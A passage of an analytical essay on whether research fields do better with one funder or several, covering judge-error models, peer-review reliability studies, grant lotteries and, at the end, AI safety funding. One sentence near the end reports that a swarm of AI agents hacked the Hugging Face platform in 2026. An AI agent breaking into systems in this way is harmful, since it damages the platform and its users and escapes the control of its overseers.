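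A lone funder can see when a project it supported fails, but it has no easy way to learn which good projects it rejected, because they never happen. The funder in the example rejects 76 proposals, four of them good. A second funder would support about seventeen of the 76, including an average of 2.4 good ones, and their success would show the first funder which good proposals it had missed. A lone funder could look for its own mistakes by supporting seventeen rejected proposals at random, but it would find only 0.9 of the good ones on average.

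Applicants also adapt to funders' tastes. Suppose a researcher thinks that method A has a 20% chance of solving her problem and method B has a 30% chance. The only funder approves 50% of proposals that use A and 10% of those that use B. Her chance of getting funded and succeeding is 10% with A and 3% with B, so she proposes A. If a second funder has the opposite taste, either proposal has a 55% chance of being funded by at least one of them, so she proposes B. With only one funder, few researchers propose B, and the funder may conclude that few think it promising, when they are avoiding it because it rarely gets funded.

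Funders that are hard to satisfy may also discourage people from developing ideas. Sah and Stiglitz note that a hierarchy, which accepts fewer projects, has to offer larger rewards to get the same effort from inventors. If a good project has a 36% chance of approval instead of 84%, the reward has to be 2.3 times as large.

Finally, a single funder's performance depends heavily on who runs it. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, model how decision-makers appoint other decision-makers, and find that the quality of managers varies more over time in a centralized system. A highly capable person at the top improves many appointments at once, and a poor one presumably worsens as many. So a field with one funder might do very well for a decade and very badly for the next.

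### Between one funder and many

Requiring some, but not all, of the judges to agree is often better than either extreme. If there are three such judges and one project in ten is good, the best rule depends on the stakes.

| Approvals needed out of three | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved | Best when a good project is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 22% | 1% | a third to twice the loss on a bad one |
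| Two | 65% | 10% | 2 to 12 times the loss |
| One | 94% | 49% | more than 12 times the loss |

Requiring two approvals out of three is the best rule over a wide range of conditions. If each judge alone would approve 60% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, this rule approves more of the good projects and fewer of the bad ones than a single judge does. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) show that the best rule is a majority when judges are as likely to reject a good project as to approve a bad one and the average project breaks even. When proposals are worse, more approvals should be required. Three foundations could adopt the two-out-of-three rule without merging, by agreeing to pay jointly for any project that two of them want.

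Funders can also share information and still decide separately. If they exchange scores, each can come close to the 4.9 good projects in ten that averaging achieves, and no cascade starts. Each should score the projects before seeing the others' scores, so that they don't adopt one another's mistakes.

Relying on the better of two judges is sometimes more accurate than averaging their opinions. *Organizational Decision Making* compares a single decider, delegation to experts, majority voting and averaging, and finds that their performance depends on how broad an organization's knowledge is and how its environment changes. If two judges err independently, a plain average is less accurate than the better judge alone when the other's typical error is more than about 1.7 times as large. A field whose funders specialize may therefore do better by passing a proposal to the funder that understands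 it than by averaging their judgments.

Dangerous work calls for a different arrangement, in which funders keep separate budgets but a common board can veto any project that might be dangerous. Suppose ten funders each have an independent 5% chance of approving a harmful project. At least one will approve it in 40% of cases. If the board also errs 5% of the time, independently of the funders, the project goes ahead in only 2% of cases. Ordinary projects don't go to the board, so those rejected by one funder can still be funded by another.

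Under this design, a funder who underestimates a danger is also least likely to refer the project to the board, so the funders have to agree in advance which kinds of work the board must see. For that work, the board brings back the faults of a single judge. Vetoes also need more communication than approvals do. Sah and Stiglitz observe that independent funders need not tell one another anything, whereas a veto works only if everyone hears about it.

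### Tests on investors

Researchers have tested these structures mostly on investors, who learn their results much sooner than research funders do. In *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (2012), Csaszar ran what he describes as the first large test of Sah and Stiglitz's model, using 153,457 stock purchases by 609 American mutual funds between late 2004 and early 2007. He classified each fund by whether one manager chose its stocks, several managers had to agree, or any one of several could buy alone. He compared each fund's purchases with random selections from the stocks it might have bought.

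The results matched the model. Funds whose managers could buy alone bought an average of 26 stocks per quarter, compared with 16 for funds whose managers had to agree. The funds that let managers buy alone missed fewer stocks that rose but bought more that fell. Funds with one manager were in between, though not by a statistically reliable margin. Csaszar estimates that missing fewer good stocks, to roughly this extent, would raise a 10% annual return to 11.3%, but the extra bad purchases would reduce that gain.

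Only 52 of the funds in Csaszar's study let managers buy alone. The funds also chose their own structures, so other differences between them may explain some of the pattern. The descriptions of the funds date from after the purchases, although Csaszar estimates that fewer than 1% of funds change structure in a year. Structure and the other factors he measured explained only about 2% of the variation in missed opportunities. This isn't surprising, because stock prices are close to random, and structure may have a larger effect where skill matters more.

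In *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure*, Piezunka and Schilke tested whether people vote differently when the voting rule changes. They begin with the venture capital firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson, which was missing promising companies because too few partners would vote for the same one. The firm decided that a single yes would be enough, but the partners then became much less willing to vote yes, and the change did not have the intended effect.

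In one of Piezunka and Schilke's ten experiments, 140 business students, in teams of three to five, each voted on whether to invest in nine start-ups. Students voted for an average of 2.86 start-ups when their team needed only one yes, and 3.89 when it needed two. They voted without discussion under randomly assigned rules, so the rule itself must have caused the difference. Sah and Stiglitz predicted this greater caution under the one-yes rule for a polyarchy, and it resembles the correction that Bostrom and colleagues recommend.

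By a rough calculation, the students' caution canceled about 40% of the increase in investments expected from the looser rule. If team members vote independently and are equally likely to vote for each start-up, a team of five that needs two votes invests in about 6.4 of the nine. Requiring only one vote would raise that to 8.5 if nobody changed their behavior, but because the students became more cautious, it rises only to about 7.7. A field that adds funders to support more unusual work should expect each funder to become choosier, at least if the funders know about one another.

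## What does the evidence from real funding systems show?

Research funders are harder to study than mutual funds because most grants take years to show results and most rejected projects never happen. Researchers have therefore mostly measured what they can observe sooner, such as whether different reviewers prefer the same proposals and how many papers a grant produces. Several of the results are relevant to the models, but almost no one has compared a field with one funder to a similar field with several.

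### How much of a decision is chance?

In 2009, Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council used 45 panels of seven to thirteen members to choose among 2,705 ordinary project proposals, and funded the 620 whose average scores were above the funding line. In *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011) estimated how many of those decisions a slightly different panel would have reversed. They simulated alternative panels by drawing at random from the scores each proposal had received, allowing repeats.

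Suppose a panel's seven members score a proposal 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 6, an average of 5.14. One redrawn panel might give it 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 and 6, an average of 4.86. If the funding line is 5, the proposal would be funded with the real panel but not with the redrawn one.

Only 255 of the 620 funded proposals stayed above the funding line in every redraw, and 423 of the rejected proposals rose above it at least once. One proposal ranked anywhere from fifth best to last in its panel.

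These figures overstate the role of chance in one way and understate it in another. A proposal counts as "sometimes funded" if even one redraw changed its outcome, so not all 788 proposals in that group had close to an even chance of funding. But redrawing only reshuffles opinions that the real panel held after a discussion usually led by the same two members, and different reviewers might have had opinions that nobody on that panel held. Graves and colleagues expected two separate panels to disagree more than their own figures suggest.

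In one experiment, new reviewers reassessed 75 proposals that the US National Science Foundation had funded and 75 that it had rejected. The decision changed for a quarter of the proposals. Tossing a coin would have changed about half, so the result was about halfway between perfect agreement and chance.

The largest recent study comes from Norway. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected 134,991 reviews from four funders and published their analysis plan in advance. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the proposals rather than from other sources, such as reviewers' tastes. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 at the least consistent funder to 0.29 at the most consistent. Averaging the four or five reviews that these two funders usually obtained raised reliability to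 0.50 and 0.65. To reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, they would need fourteen and eight reviewers per proposal, respectively.

To see what these numbers mean for funding decisions, suppose two panels independently judge the same proposals, scores follow a bell curve, and each panel funds the top fifth. With a reliability of 0.50, the second panel would also fund 44% of the proposals the first one funds. With a reliability of 0.65, it would fund 53% of them. If the panels drew lots instead, the overlap would be 20%. A proposal the first panel rejects would have a 12% to 14% chance of winning funding from the second, depending on the reliability.

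A project rejected by one funder therefore does get a real second chance at another, as in Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy. Whether this helps good projects more than bad ones depends on how well reviewers' scores track quality, which can't be determined from how often reviewers agree. Hesselberg and colleagues note that very high agreement may even mean the reviewers are too alike to catch each other's oversights.

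They also looked for causes of the disagreement. Some reviewers consistently score differently from their colleagues, but this explained only 3% of the variation in disagreement, and more than half of the variation had no identified source. Outside experts chosen for their knowledge of a subject disagreed more than panel members did, by about 15% of the average disagreement. Since funders match reviewers to proposals instead of assigning them at random, the experts may have received proposals that were harder to judge. Still, the pattern suggests that finding better-qualified reviewers probably would not be enough to make a funder's decisions consistent.

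### What happens when reviewers talk

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) replicated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. They concluded that the outcome seemed to depend more on which reviewer got an application than on the research it proposed.

In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (2017), team members Molly Carnes and Elizabeth Pier reported how much reviewers agreed before and after discussion, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterward, agreement was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between panels.

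Discussion seems to have led each panel to settle on its own view. If it had helped reviewers recognize the better applications, separate panels should have moved toward the same answers. If we treat 0.67 as the correlation between members' errors, the formula for correlated judges implies that ten panelists provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. A funder who reads only the final scores would see a confident panel and could not tell that another panel would have chosen differently.

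An important weakness of the experiment is that the NIH had eventually funded every application in it, some immediately and others after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. Without the hopeless applications, reviewers have less to agree about. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund weaker applications 81% to 82% of the time, but agreed on the strongest only 33% to 35% of the time. The reviewers' expertise made no difference.

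Part of that gap arises because reviewers consider far fewer applications fundable than not. If the percentages measure how often a second reviewer confirms the first one's verdict, they imply that reviewers consider about 22% of applications fundable. Two people who picked 22% of applications at random would agree on 78% of those the first judged weak and 22% of those the first judged strong, so the real reviewers did only a little better than chance.

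Not every study finds such disagreement. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, which covers a large European program of research fellowships and training grants, reports high agreement among reviewers' independent scores and between those scores and the final one. Groups of about three experts discussed each proposal separately. The study suggests that the high quality of the proposals may partly explain the agreement.

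That explanation would make the agreement less useful to a funder, who needs to rank the proposals. If every proposal deserves between 85 and 95 points out of 100, two reviewers will rarely differ by much, yet they could easily rank the proposals in opposite orders. Agreement can therefore be high while reliability is low, which is one reason why studies that use different measures can seem to contradict each other.

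### Do the scores predict anything?

Reviewers who disagree might still be right on average. The direct test is whether projects with better scores accomplish more. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* concludes that the scores are a poor guide to what grants produce, and warns that peer review is a limited tool when only about 10% of applications succeed. A research review cited by Hesselberg and colleagues also found that peer review predicts future performance weakly at best.

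These tests can only include projects that won funding. A university that admitted the top tenth of applicants on an entrance exam would probably find that exam scores barely predicted which of its students did best, even if the exam had kept out many who would have failed. Grant panels may similarly be good at identifying weak proposals but poor at ranking strong ones.

Avin's simulation assumes that the agency correctly ranks every project it can see, but the evidence suggests that real peer review is less accurate. If panels can't reliably rank the strong proposals, choosing among those proposals by lottery loses less than the simulation implies. The evidence doesn't support a lottery among all applicants, because that would also discard whatever panels achieve by screening.

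### Familiar and unfamiliar work

A panel's errors would matter more for exploration if they always disfavored the same kind of project. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) argue in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* that a reviewer's score depends on the "intellectual distance" between the proposal and the reviewer's expertise.

*Evaluating New Ideas* (Foss 2014) reports that an early draft by Boudreau and colleagues, which examined the grant process at a major research university, found that reviewers treated proposals more harshly the closer the proposals were to the reviewers' own field. This is the opposite of the folklore Foss describes among grant applicants, that economists routinely reject projects from outside economics. Specialists may notice flaws that outsiders miss, or they may hold familiar work to a higher standard.

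This complicates Avin's picture, in which the agency rejects unfamiliar projects without considering their merits. It also means that a funder who compares scores across subjects could mistake specialists' harsher scores for evidence of weaker proposals, if specialists review some proposals and outsiders review others. But a proposal's distance from one reviewer's expertise doesn't measure its novelty. A heart surgeon would be far from their expertise when reviewing a conventional study of wheat, but might be close to it when reviewing a radical idea about heart surgery.

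Averaging reviewers' scores can also put novel proposals at a disadvantage, even if no reviewer dislikes novelty. Suppose five reviewers score a radical proposal 7, 7, 7, 3 and 3 on a seven-point scale, and a safe one 6, 6, 6, 5 and 5. The radical proposal averages 5.4 and the safe one 5.6, so a panel that funds the higher average picks the safe one. Graves and colleagues cite earlier evidence that panels are more risk-averse than individuals, and they suspect that fierce competition already keeps out pioneering proposals.

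If three reviewers see a chance of a breakthrough that the other two miss, the average score hides it. A funder could set aside some money for proposals with a few very enthusiastic reviewers, or a second funder could fund them. Either approach would also fund proposals that three reviewers had overrated.

### Larger grants or more of them?

Funders also have to decide how much to give each project. Suppes's logarithmic function implies diminishing returns and favors spreading the money, while Kitcher's S-shaped function can favor concentrating it. Most of the measurements support spreading the money.

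Parhizkari and Ghiasi (2026), in *Patterns of Research Funding Across Research Subjects*, summarize two studies of how funding relates to research results. In Canada, Mongeon and colleagues (2016) found that the best-funded researchers did not significantly outperform their peers in output or scientific impact. In the United States, Wahls (2018) found that less prestigious institutions with NIH grants produced 65% more publications and 35% more citation impact per dollar than more prestigious ones. Canada's science and engineering agency has nevertheless moved toward fewer, larger grants. Parhizkari and Ghiasi found that its total funding rose between 2001 and 2024 while the number of grants fell, especially after 2017.

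The per-dollar figures are averages, but a funder needs to know how much additional money would produce. Suppose a small institution produces ten papers from $1 million and a large one produces 36 from $6 million. The small institution is 67% more productive per dollar. But another $1 million might produce eight more papers at the large institution if it has already paid for its equipment, and only four at the small one if all its researchers are busy. Wahls's comparison makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because institutions don't receive their money at random.

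Papers and citations may also be the wrong things to count. Ten laboratories that publish steadily on the same mistaken assumption will look productive even if none of them solves the problem. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, accept that some efforts, such as the Human Genome Project, require large consortia by design. Dividing that project's budget equally among hundreds of laboratories might have produced more papers without sequencing the genome.

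Large grants often pay for large teams, which seem to explore differently from small ones. Wu, Li and Evans (2018) worked with another colleague to analyze more than 50 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014, and they describe the analysis in *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction*. Smaller teams drew on older and less popular work and were more likely to disrupt what came before, while larger teams built on recent, popular ideas. This may reflect a sensible division of labor in which small teams find new ideas and large ones develop them, so a funder shouldn't assume that breaking up a large team would make its members explore more.

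Studies of output per dollar can also miss the cost of running and entering grant competitions, which can be large relative to small grants. Graves and colleagues surveyed Australian applicants and found that a typical proposal took 22 working days to prepare. The competition cost about 48 million Australian dollars, of which applicants bore 85%. That is about $77,000 for each grant awarded, or roughly an eighth of the average grant. If the council had made its grants a tenth of the size and kept the same forms and success rate, the competition would have cost more than the money it gave out.

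The block grants in Sakamoto's simulation avoid most of this work, because nobody has to compete for them. A polyarchy of several funders adds to it, because rejected applicants apply again and do most of the extra work themselves. If the funders accepted the same application form, researchers could get a second chance without another 22 days of work.

The survey covered 54 proposals from two institutes in Brisbane, so the total is a rough estimate.

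### Close-knit communities and replication

The best evidence on centralization concerns researchers instead of funders. The study of drugs and genes by Danchev and colleagues, mentioned earlier with Zollman's models, covered 51,292 published claims that a drug increases or decreases the activity of a gene in human tissue. A claim passed if automated experiments showed an effect in the same direction, which would happen about half the time by chance.

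Most of the claims came from a single paper. Among the claims that the automated experiments could test consistently across different conditions, those with little support in the literature passed about 60% of the time. Claims with the strongest support, averaging about seven papers each, passed almost 50% more often than chance would predict. So repetition helps, but much less when the same people repeat the work.

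The comparison between communities covers 2,493 claims, each supported by several papers. A community is more centralized when a few authors wrote most of the papers on a claim. The odds that a claim passed were 64% lower in the most centralized communities than in the least centralized. If a claim from the least centralized community had a 75% chance of passing, for example, one from the most centralized would have a 52% chance, barely better than guessing.

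Papers that shared an author contradicted each other about 1% of the time, compared with 11% for papers by separate teams, yet claims with more independent support were more likely to hold up. Papers from centralized communities also tended to use the same methods and cite the same earlier work, so a result that appears to have been confirmed many times may be the same mistake repeated.

Researchers who work closely together may hold on to a doubtful result of their own. This resembles the effect of correlated errors more than the Zollman effect, in which researchers who share too much evidence give up on a good option. Both problems are reasons to value independence, but a funder would respond to them differently. Protecting a neglected approach would address the Zollman effect, while paying an unconnected team to check a popular claim with a different method would address attachment to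 doubtful results.

The 2,493 claims are only about 5% of the total, because most claims appeared in only one paper. The automated experiments also have errors, and nobody knows whether the pattern holds outside studies of drugs and genes. The result does not directly show how many funders a field should have, since one agency could pay for many separate teams. Centralization also has benefits. Danchev and colleagues note that researchers who have worked together before are more productive and more likely to complete their projects and win funding. Funders may therefore be unintentionally encouraging close-knit communities.

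A community's early history may also affect who joins it. In a smaller analysis of 295 well-supported claims, communities were more centralized when the first confirmation shared an author with the original paper (an average score of 0.62) than when it came from an independent team (0.40). Danchev and colleagues suggest that dense communities discourage outsiders, an idea they trace to *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, a study of leading scientists by Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin. They call their result exploratory. Another possible explanation is that some questions need rare equipment, so only a few people can work on them.

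Li and colleagues found a similar association in physics, where denser, more centralized collaboration went with a sharp narrowing of ideas. They don't claim to know which causes which. People may study fewer topics because they work together, or work together because they study the same topics.

Narrowing may be efficient for a time. Wu and colleagues describe work by Andrey Rzhetsky and others on how biomedical researchers chose topics, based on millions of papers and patents over thirty years. Researchers clustered around popular drugs and mechanisms, which was productive when a field was young and little had been tested. In mature fields it led to crowding, because failed attempts went unpublished and other people repeated them. In simulations, other strategies explored mature fields much more efficiently but required individual scientists to take more risk.

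Dasgupta and Maskin argue that competing teams choose projects that are too similar. Judging by Rzhetsky's result, part of the duplication in mature fields seems to come from missing information. A funder could reduce it by requiring grantees to report their failures, which is much cheaper than paying people to change topics. But even a "young" field in Rzhetsky's study is part of biomedicine, with established ways of testing a drug, so the advantage of clustering early may not extend to fields that have no agreed tests.

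### Lotteries and larger juries

If panels can't reliably distinguish similar proposals, a funder can either stop trying to rank them or collect more opinions. Graves and colleagues proposed in 2011 that panels sort proposals into those to fund, those to reject and a middle group to be decided by lottery. At the time, they knew of no research funder that used lotteries. The Health Research Council of New Zealand, the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany and the British Academy have since awarded some grants by lottery among proposals that reviewers considered good enough.

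Grant lotteries are more informative than ordinary grants because chance decides who wins. A funder can follow the winners and losers to find out what the money achieved, without worrying that the winners had better ideas to begin with. The losers' later careers also help to show what happens to good projects that a funder turns away.

To learn whether lotteries choose better projects than panels, a funder would have to use both methods on similar proposals and compare the results. If 25% of the projects chosen by panel turned out to be important, compared with 20% of those chosen by lottery, the funder would need about 1,100 grants of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A scheme that made 50 grants a year in total would take more than forty years. A funder could learn sooner whether lotteries save time, attract different applicants or seem fair, but success on those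 measures would not show that lotteries improve exploration.

Collecting more opinions is easier to evaluate. *Applicants as reviewers* examines a competition in which the applicants reviewed one another's proposals while a conventional panel worked in parallel. The applicants wrote 1,387 reviews of all 140 proposals, about ten for each, and the panelists wrote 140 reviews of the 70 shortlisted proposals, two for each. The applicants gave an average score of 5.8 and the panelists 5.9. This is weak evidence that the two methods would choose the same projects, because two groups can give the same average score while disagreeing about every proposal, and the panel scored only the shortlist.

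The larger number of reviews could matter more than the averages. If a single review has a reliability of 0.2, as in Norway, the average of two has a reliability of 0.33 and the average of ten has 0.71. The applicants spent about 1,760 hours on reviews, compared with about 280 for the panel, so the funder would gain reliability by using more of its applicants' time. Applicants also have a stake in the outcome, and people who all work on the same fashionable topic may share the same blind spots, in which case their ten reviews would provide much less information than ten independent ones.

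### Projects with several funders

A few studies examine whether research does better with money from several sources. *Matching Researchers to Funding Calls* (Arroyo-Machado, Lázaro-Soraluce et al., 2026) cites Ding and Bu (2025), among others, for the conclusion that funding improves research, but that the effect depends on how diverse the sources are and rarely appears quickly. This seems to favor several funders, though paying for a project from several sources is very different from having several independent judges in a field.

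Good projects attract more funders. Suppose half of all projects are good, and each of two funders independently approves 60% of the good ones and 20% of the others. Then 90% of the projects that both support are good, compared with 60% of those that only one supports. Projects with two funders would look much better even if the second grant achieved nothing. A researcher could try to correct for this by comparing projects of similar quality, but that requires a measure of quality from before the grants.

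Having several grants is also so common that it is weak evidence of a project's independence. Parhizkari and Ghiasi report that the share of scientific articles that drew on more than three funded projects rose from about 25% in 2011 to 32% in 2020. Several of an article's grants may have come from one agency, or from agencies that rely on the same reviewers.

The Norwegian data can't settle the matter either, although they include four funders. Each application in the data belongs to one funder, so we can't see whether another would have judged it differently. Tracking rejected proposals would be more useful. If proposals that one funder rejected and another supported did about as well as those funded at the first attempt, the second funder would clearly have added something. If they did much worse, the second funder would mostly have spent money on proposals the first was right to reject.

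Even that would measure only the value of a second chance. To learn how the number of funders affects what a whole field explores, researchers would have to follow fields as funders enter and leave. One more foundation makes little difference to a field such as cancer research, which already has many. A foundation that enters or leaves a small field can change it completely, but such events are rare, and new funders tend to arrive when a field is already becoming popular.

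## What do the models imply for a small field without a settled paradigm?

AI safety research tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse it or because it pursues goals nobody intended. The field is young, its members often call it preparadigmatic, and most of its money comes from a few foundations. Whether one body or several should allocate that money depends on how many people work in the field, what they disagree about and who pays them.

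### People and problems

In September 2025, organizations that work mainly on AI safety had about 1,100 full-time staff, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research, and the rest worked on policy, governance and advocacy. These outside estimates leave out many Chinese groups and the academics who study safety under another name, and they include only about 90 technical staff across four large AI companies.

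The technical researchers were spread unevenly across subjects. If each organization counts under its main subject, about 120 people worked on interpretability, which studies how AI systems work internally, and about 100 on evaluations, which test systems for dangerous abilities. About ten worked on AI control, which tries to keep a system from doing harm even if its goals are bad. Eight worked on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-seeking systems. Most of the others worked on the safety of language models or on a mixture of topics.

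They have no agreed way to tell which of these approaches is working. The disaster they want to prevent hasn't happened, so nobody can count successes the way a doctor counts recoveries. ILIAD, a small funder of theoretical work, says it wants to "raise the scientific standard of foundational AI alignment", according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

Funders sometimes can't agree whether a project would help or hurt. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organizes grants for Skype co-creator Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, for Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. That year it asked nine outside organizations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose benefits and harms were "in live debate". Its main round recommended 115 grants in all. Some of the disputed proposals may have been for public campaigns instead of research, but a field with a settled paradigm would rarely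 have so many disputed proposals.

### Who pays

*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate that the whole field spent about $9 million in 2017. Manifund, itself a small funder, lists about $566 million in gifts to the field in 2025 and expects about $1.85 billion in 2026, although some money may be counted twice.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Who chooses the projects |
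|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | Its own staff, who find most grants themselves |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Its own staff |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Staff who advise large donors |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Its own staff |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100M | Its own staff, with money from more than a dozen donors |
| SFF | $35M | $64M | Twelve part-time recommenders |
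| Lightcone Commons | Not yet active | $45M | Fifteen part-time evaluators |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | About one full-time person |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Its own staff, through calls on set topics |
| Four smaller funds | $7M | $33M | Staff, regrantors and donors |

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, gives away mainly the fortune of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It supplied 72% of the listed money in 2025, and Manifund's forecasts imply 54% in 2026. One measure of concentration is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of the funders' shares. By this measure the field had the equivalent of 1.8 equally large funders in 2025 and would have 3.0 in 2026. The 2026 figure is uncertain because the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November 2026.

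Counting donors is misleading because one donor can use several groups of judges, and several donors can rely on the same group. Moskovitz is paying $29 million of the $63 million in SFF's 2026 main round, so some of his money now passes through judges who don't work for Coefficient. Coefficient directed over $200 million across all its causes in 2025 from donors outside its founders' own foundation, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, so more donors rely on the same judges.

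Separate funders also share judges. At least three of the fifteen evaluators at Lightcone Commons, which began in 2026, also made recommendations for SFF in 2024 or 2025. The founder of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund sits on an advisory board at Schmidt Sciences.

A researcher turned down by one funder also can't apply to all the others. The funders that accept general applications expect to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8% of the total. Coefficient invites applications for certain programs, though, and is looking for people to found new organizations.

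The table excludes AI companies' spending on their own safety teams. Some of these companies also help pay for the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Schmidt Sciences, but nobody has published how much each gave.

### Do the models' conditions hold?

| Model | Main condition | Does AI safety meet it? | What the model favors |
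|---|---|---|---|
| Kitcher's division of labor | Everyone knows how promising each approach is | No | Dividing, unless one approach is clearly better and can absorb the whole field |
| Critical mass | An approach achieves little below a certain size | For work that needs many engineers or much computing | Fewer, larger groups |
| Zollman's networks | Evidence is weak and the community is small | Yes, but its schools also disagree about what counts as evidence | Several independent opinions |
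| Hong and Page's groups | Anyone can recognize a better solution | Rarely | Nothing definite |
| Avin's and Sakamoto's landscapes | A funder can judge few of the possible projects | Probably | Some random or broad funding |
| Portfolios with shared assumptions | One success is enough | Uncertain | Money spread over different assumptions |
| Sah and Stiglitz's judges | Judges err independently, and good projects lack only money | Partly | Several funders for ordinary work |
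| The unilateralist's curse | One project can harm everybody | For some projects | A shared veto |

Whether a field of 600 researchers is small in Kitcher's sense depends on how many people an approach can use. Suppose there are ten approaches, one with twice the ceiling of each of the others. If an approach needs 46 people to get 90% of the way to its ceiling, as in the earlier VIM example, the planner puts about 72 people on the best approach and 59 on each of the rest. If an approach needs 460 people to get that far, the planner puts about 185 on the best and 46 on each of the rest. The planner puts everyone on the best approach only if an approach needs about 2,000 people or more.

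Interpretability has about 120 people and agent foundations has eight. If each needs 46 people to get 90% of the way, interpretability would have to be about 270 times as promising to justify this division. If each needs 460, it would have to be only 1.75 times as promising. Two funders may therefore disagree about whether agent foundations is badly neglected even if they agree on how promising each subject is, because they disagree about how much labor each can absorb. Agent foundations may only be able to use a few mathematicians for now.

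Nobody knows these ceilings, and when approaches look equally good, the best allocation under Kitcher's formula is to divide researchers among them. Researchers may spread out this way even without a prize. *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”* criticizes Kitcher, arguing that truth-seekers facing nearly balanced evidence would suspend judgment and explore both theories instead of all joining the one slightly ahead. That seems plausible for AI safety, where people have spread over many approaches, although grants and jobs also influence where they go.

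In Zollman's model, sharing too much does the most damage in a small community with weak evidence. But his researchers all accept the same test, whereas in AI safety one school may not be persuaded by a result that discourages another. This disagreement protects unpopular approaches from a single unlucky experiment, though it also makes it harder for the field to agree. A bigger danger is that a funder with 70% of the money loses faith in an approach, because the researchers may be unable to continue even if they still believe in it. For AI safety, Zollman's model gives a stronger reason to want several funders who form their own opinions than to want researchers to share less.

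Panels probably can't judge most possible projects in a young field, a condition that favored lotteries in Avin's landscape simulations. But many people enter AI safety through training programs run by established researchers, so the field is closer to the closed field in Sakamoto's model, where small equal grants did better.

Nobody gives every AI safety researcher an equal sum. BlueDot Impact, a training organization, comes closest. It had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, averaging about $7,200. A grant of that size may pay for a few weeks of work or some computing, but it won't support a laboratory.

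Much of the work on interpretability, evaluations and control assumes that dangerous future systems will resemble today's language models. If they don't, many projects that look different could fail together. The biggest funder may have added to this risk. Longterm Wiki (2026), a reference site, repeats an analysis that found that 68% of the $28 million in technical safety grants recorded for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) in 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks. The figure is secondhand, and $28 million is only about a sixth of the $168 million that Coefficient says it committed that year to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding.

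It's also unclear whether one success would be enough, since safety may require several things to work at once, such as a reliable training method and good security against theft. Suppose two parts each have a 50% chance of working. If they are independent, both work 25% of the time, but if they depend on the same assumption, both work 50% of the time. A funder should therefore spread its money over different assumptions when any one approach would be enough, but has less reason to do so when the field needs all of them.

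The test for adding a funder in Sah and Stiglitz's model assumes that good projects lack money. Coefficient says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, a new funder's projects might mostly hire staff away from existing ones. But many applicants go unfunded. A $1 million round run by grantmaking.ai in 2026 funded 33 of 581 applications. There can be both a shortage of people and many unfunded applicants if funders consider most applicants unready. The case for more funders then depends on whether those funders are right.

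### The case for one expert allocator

The field has few people who can judge its projects, and splitting them among a dozen funders could leave each with a weak panel. Even Coefficient Giving is short of them. It has 43 people on AI-focused teams and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, or about $23 million per person. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), staff time is its main constraint.

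A single funder can also see the whole field and fill its gaps. In September 2026 Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, which publishes a list of organizations it wants founded and offers up to $200 million or more as they grow. A single funder can also start an organization at full size. Coefficient approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving that will work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. SFF's largest recommendation in 2025 was about $2 million, and only two other funders expect to give as much as $160 million to the whole field in 2026.

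This approach has at least one apparent success. Coefficient helped start Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and still supports it. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Redwood was one of two outside groups OpenAI called in when a swarm of AI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. But one success picked in hindsight is weak evidence about the groups Coefficient turned down.

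The argument from scarce judges is weaker than it looks, because pooling experts in one organization doesn't mean that many of them assess each grant. A typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This makes the organization fast; it approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman twelve days after the first conversation. But if those two people share a blind spot, it can determine whether a project gets any money from the field's main source.

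A public list of gaps is useful to every funder, so the field doesn't need a single allocator to get one. But the list will omit any gap that Coefficient fails to notice. The argument about size is harder to answer. Smaller funders could jointly start a large group, but they would have to agree on it first, and they may not agree on a project that few people understand.

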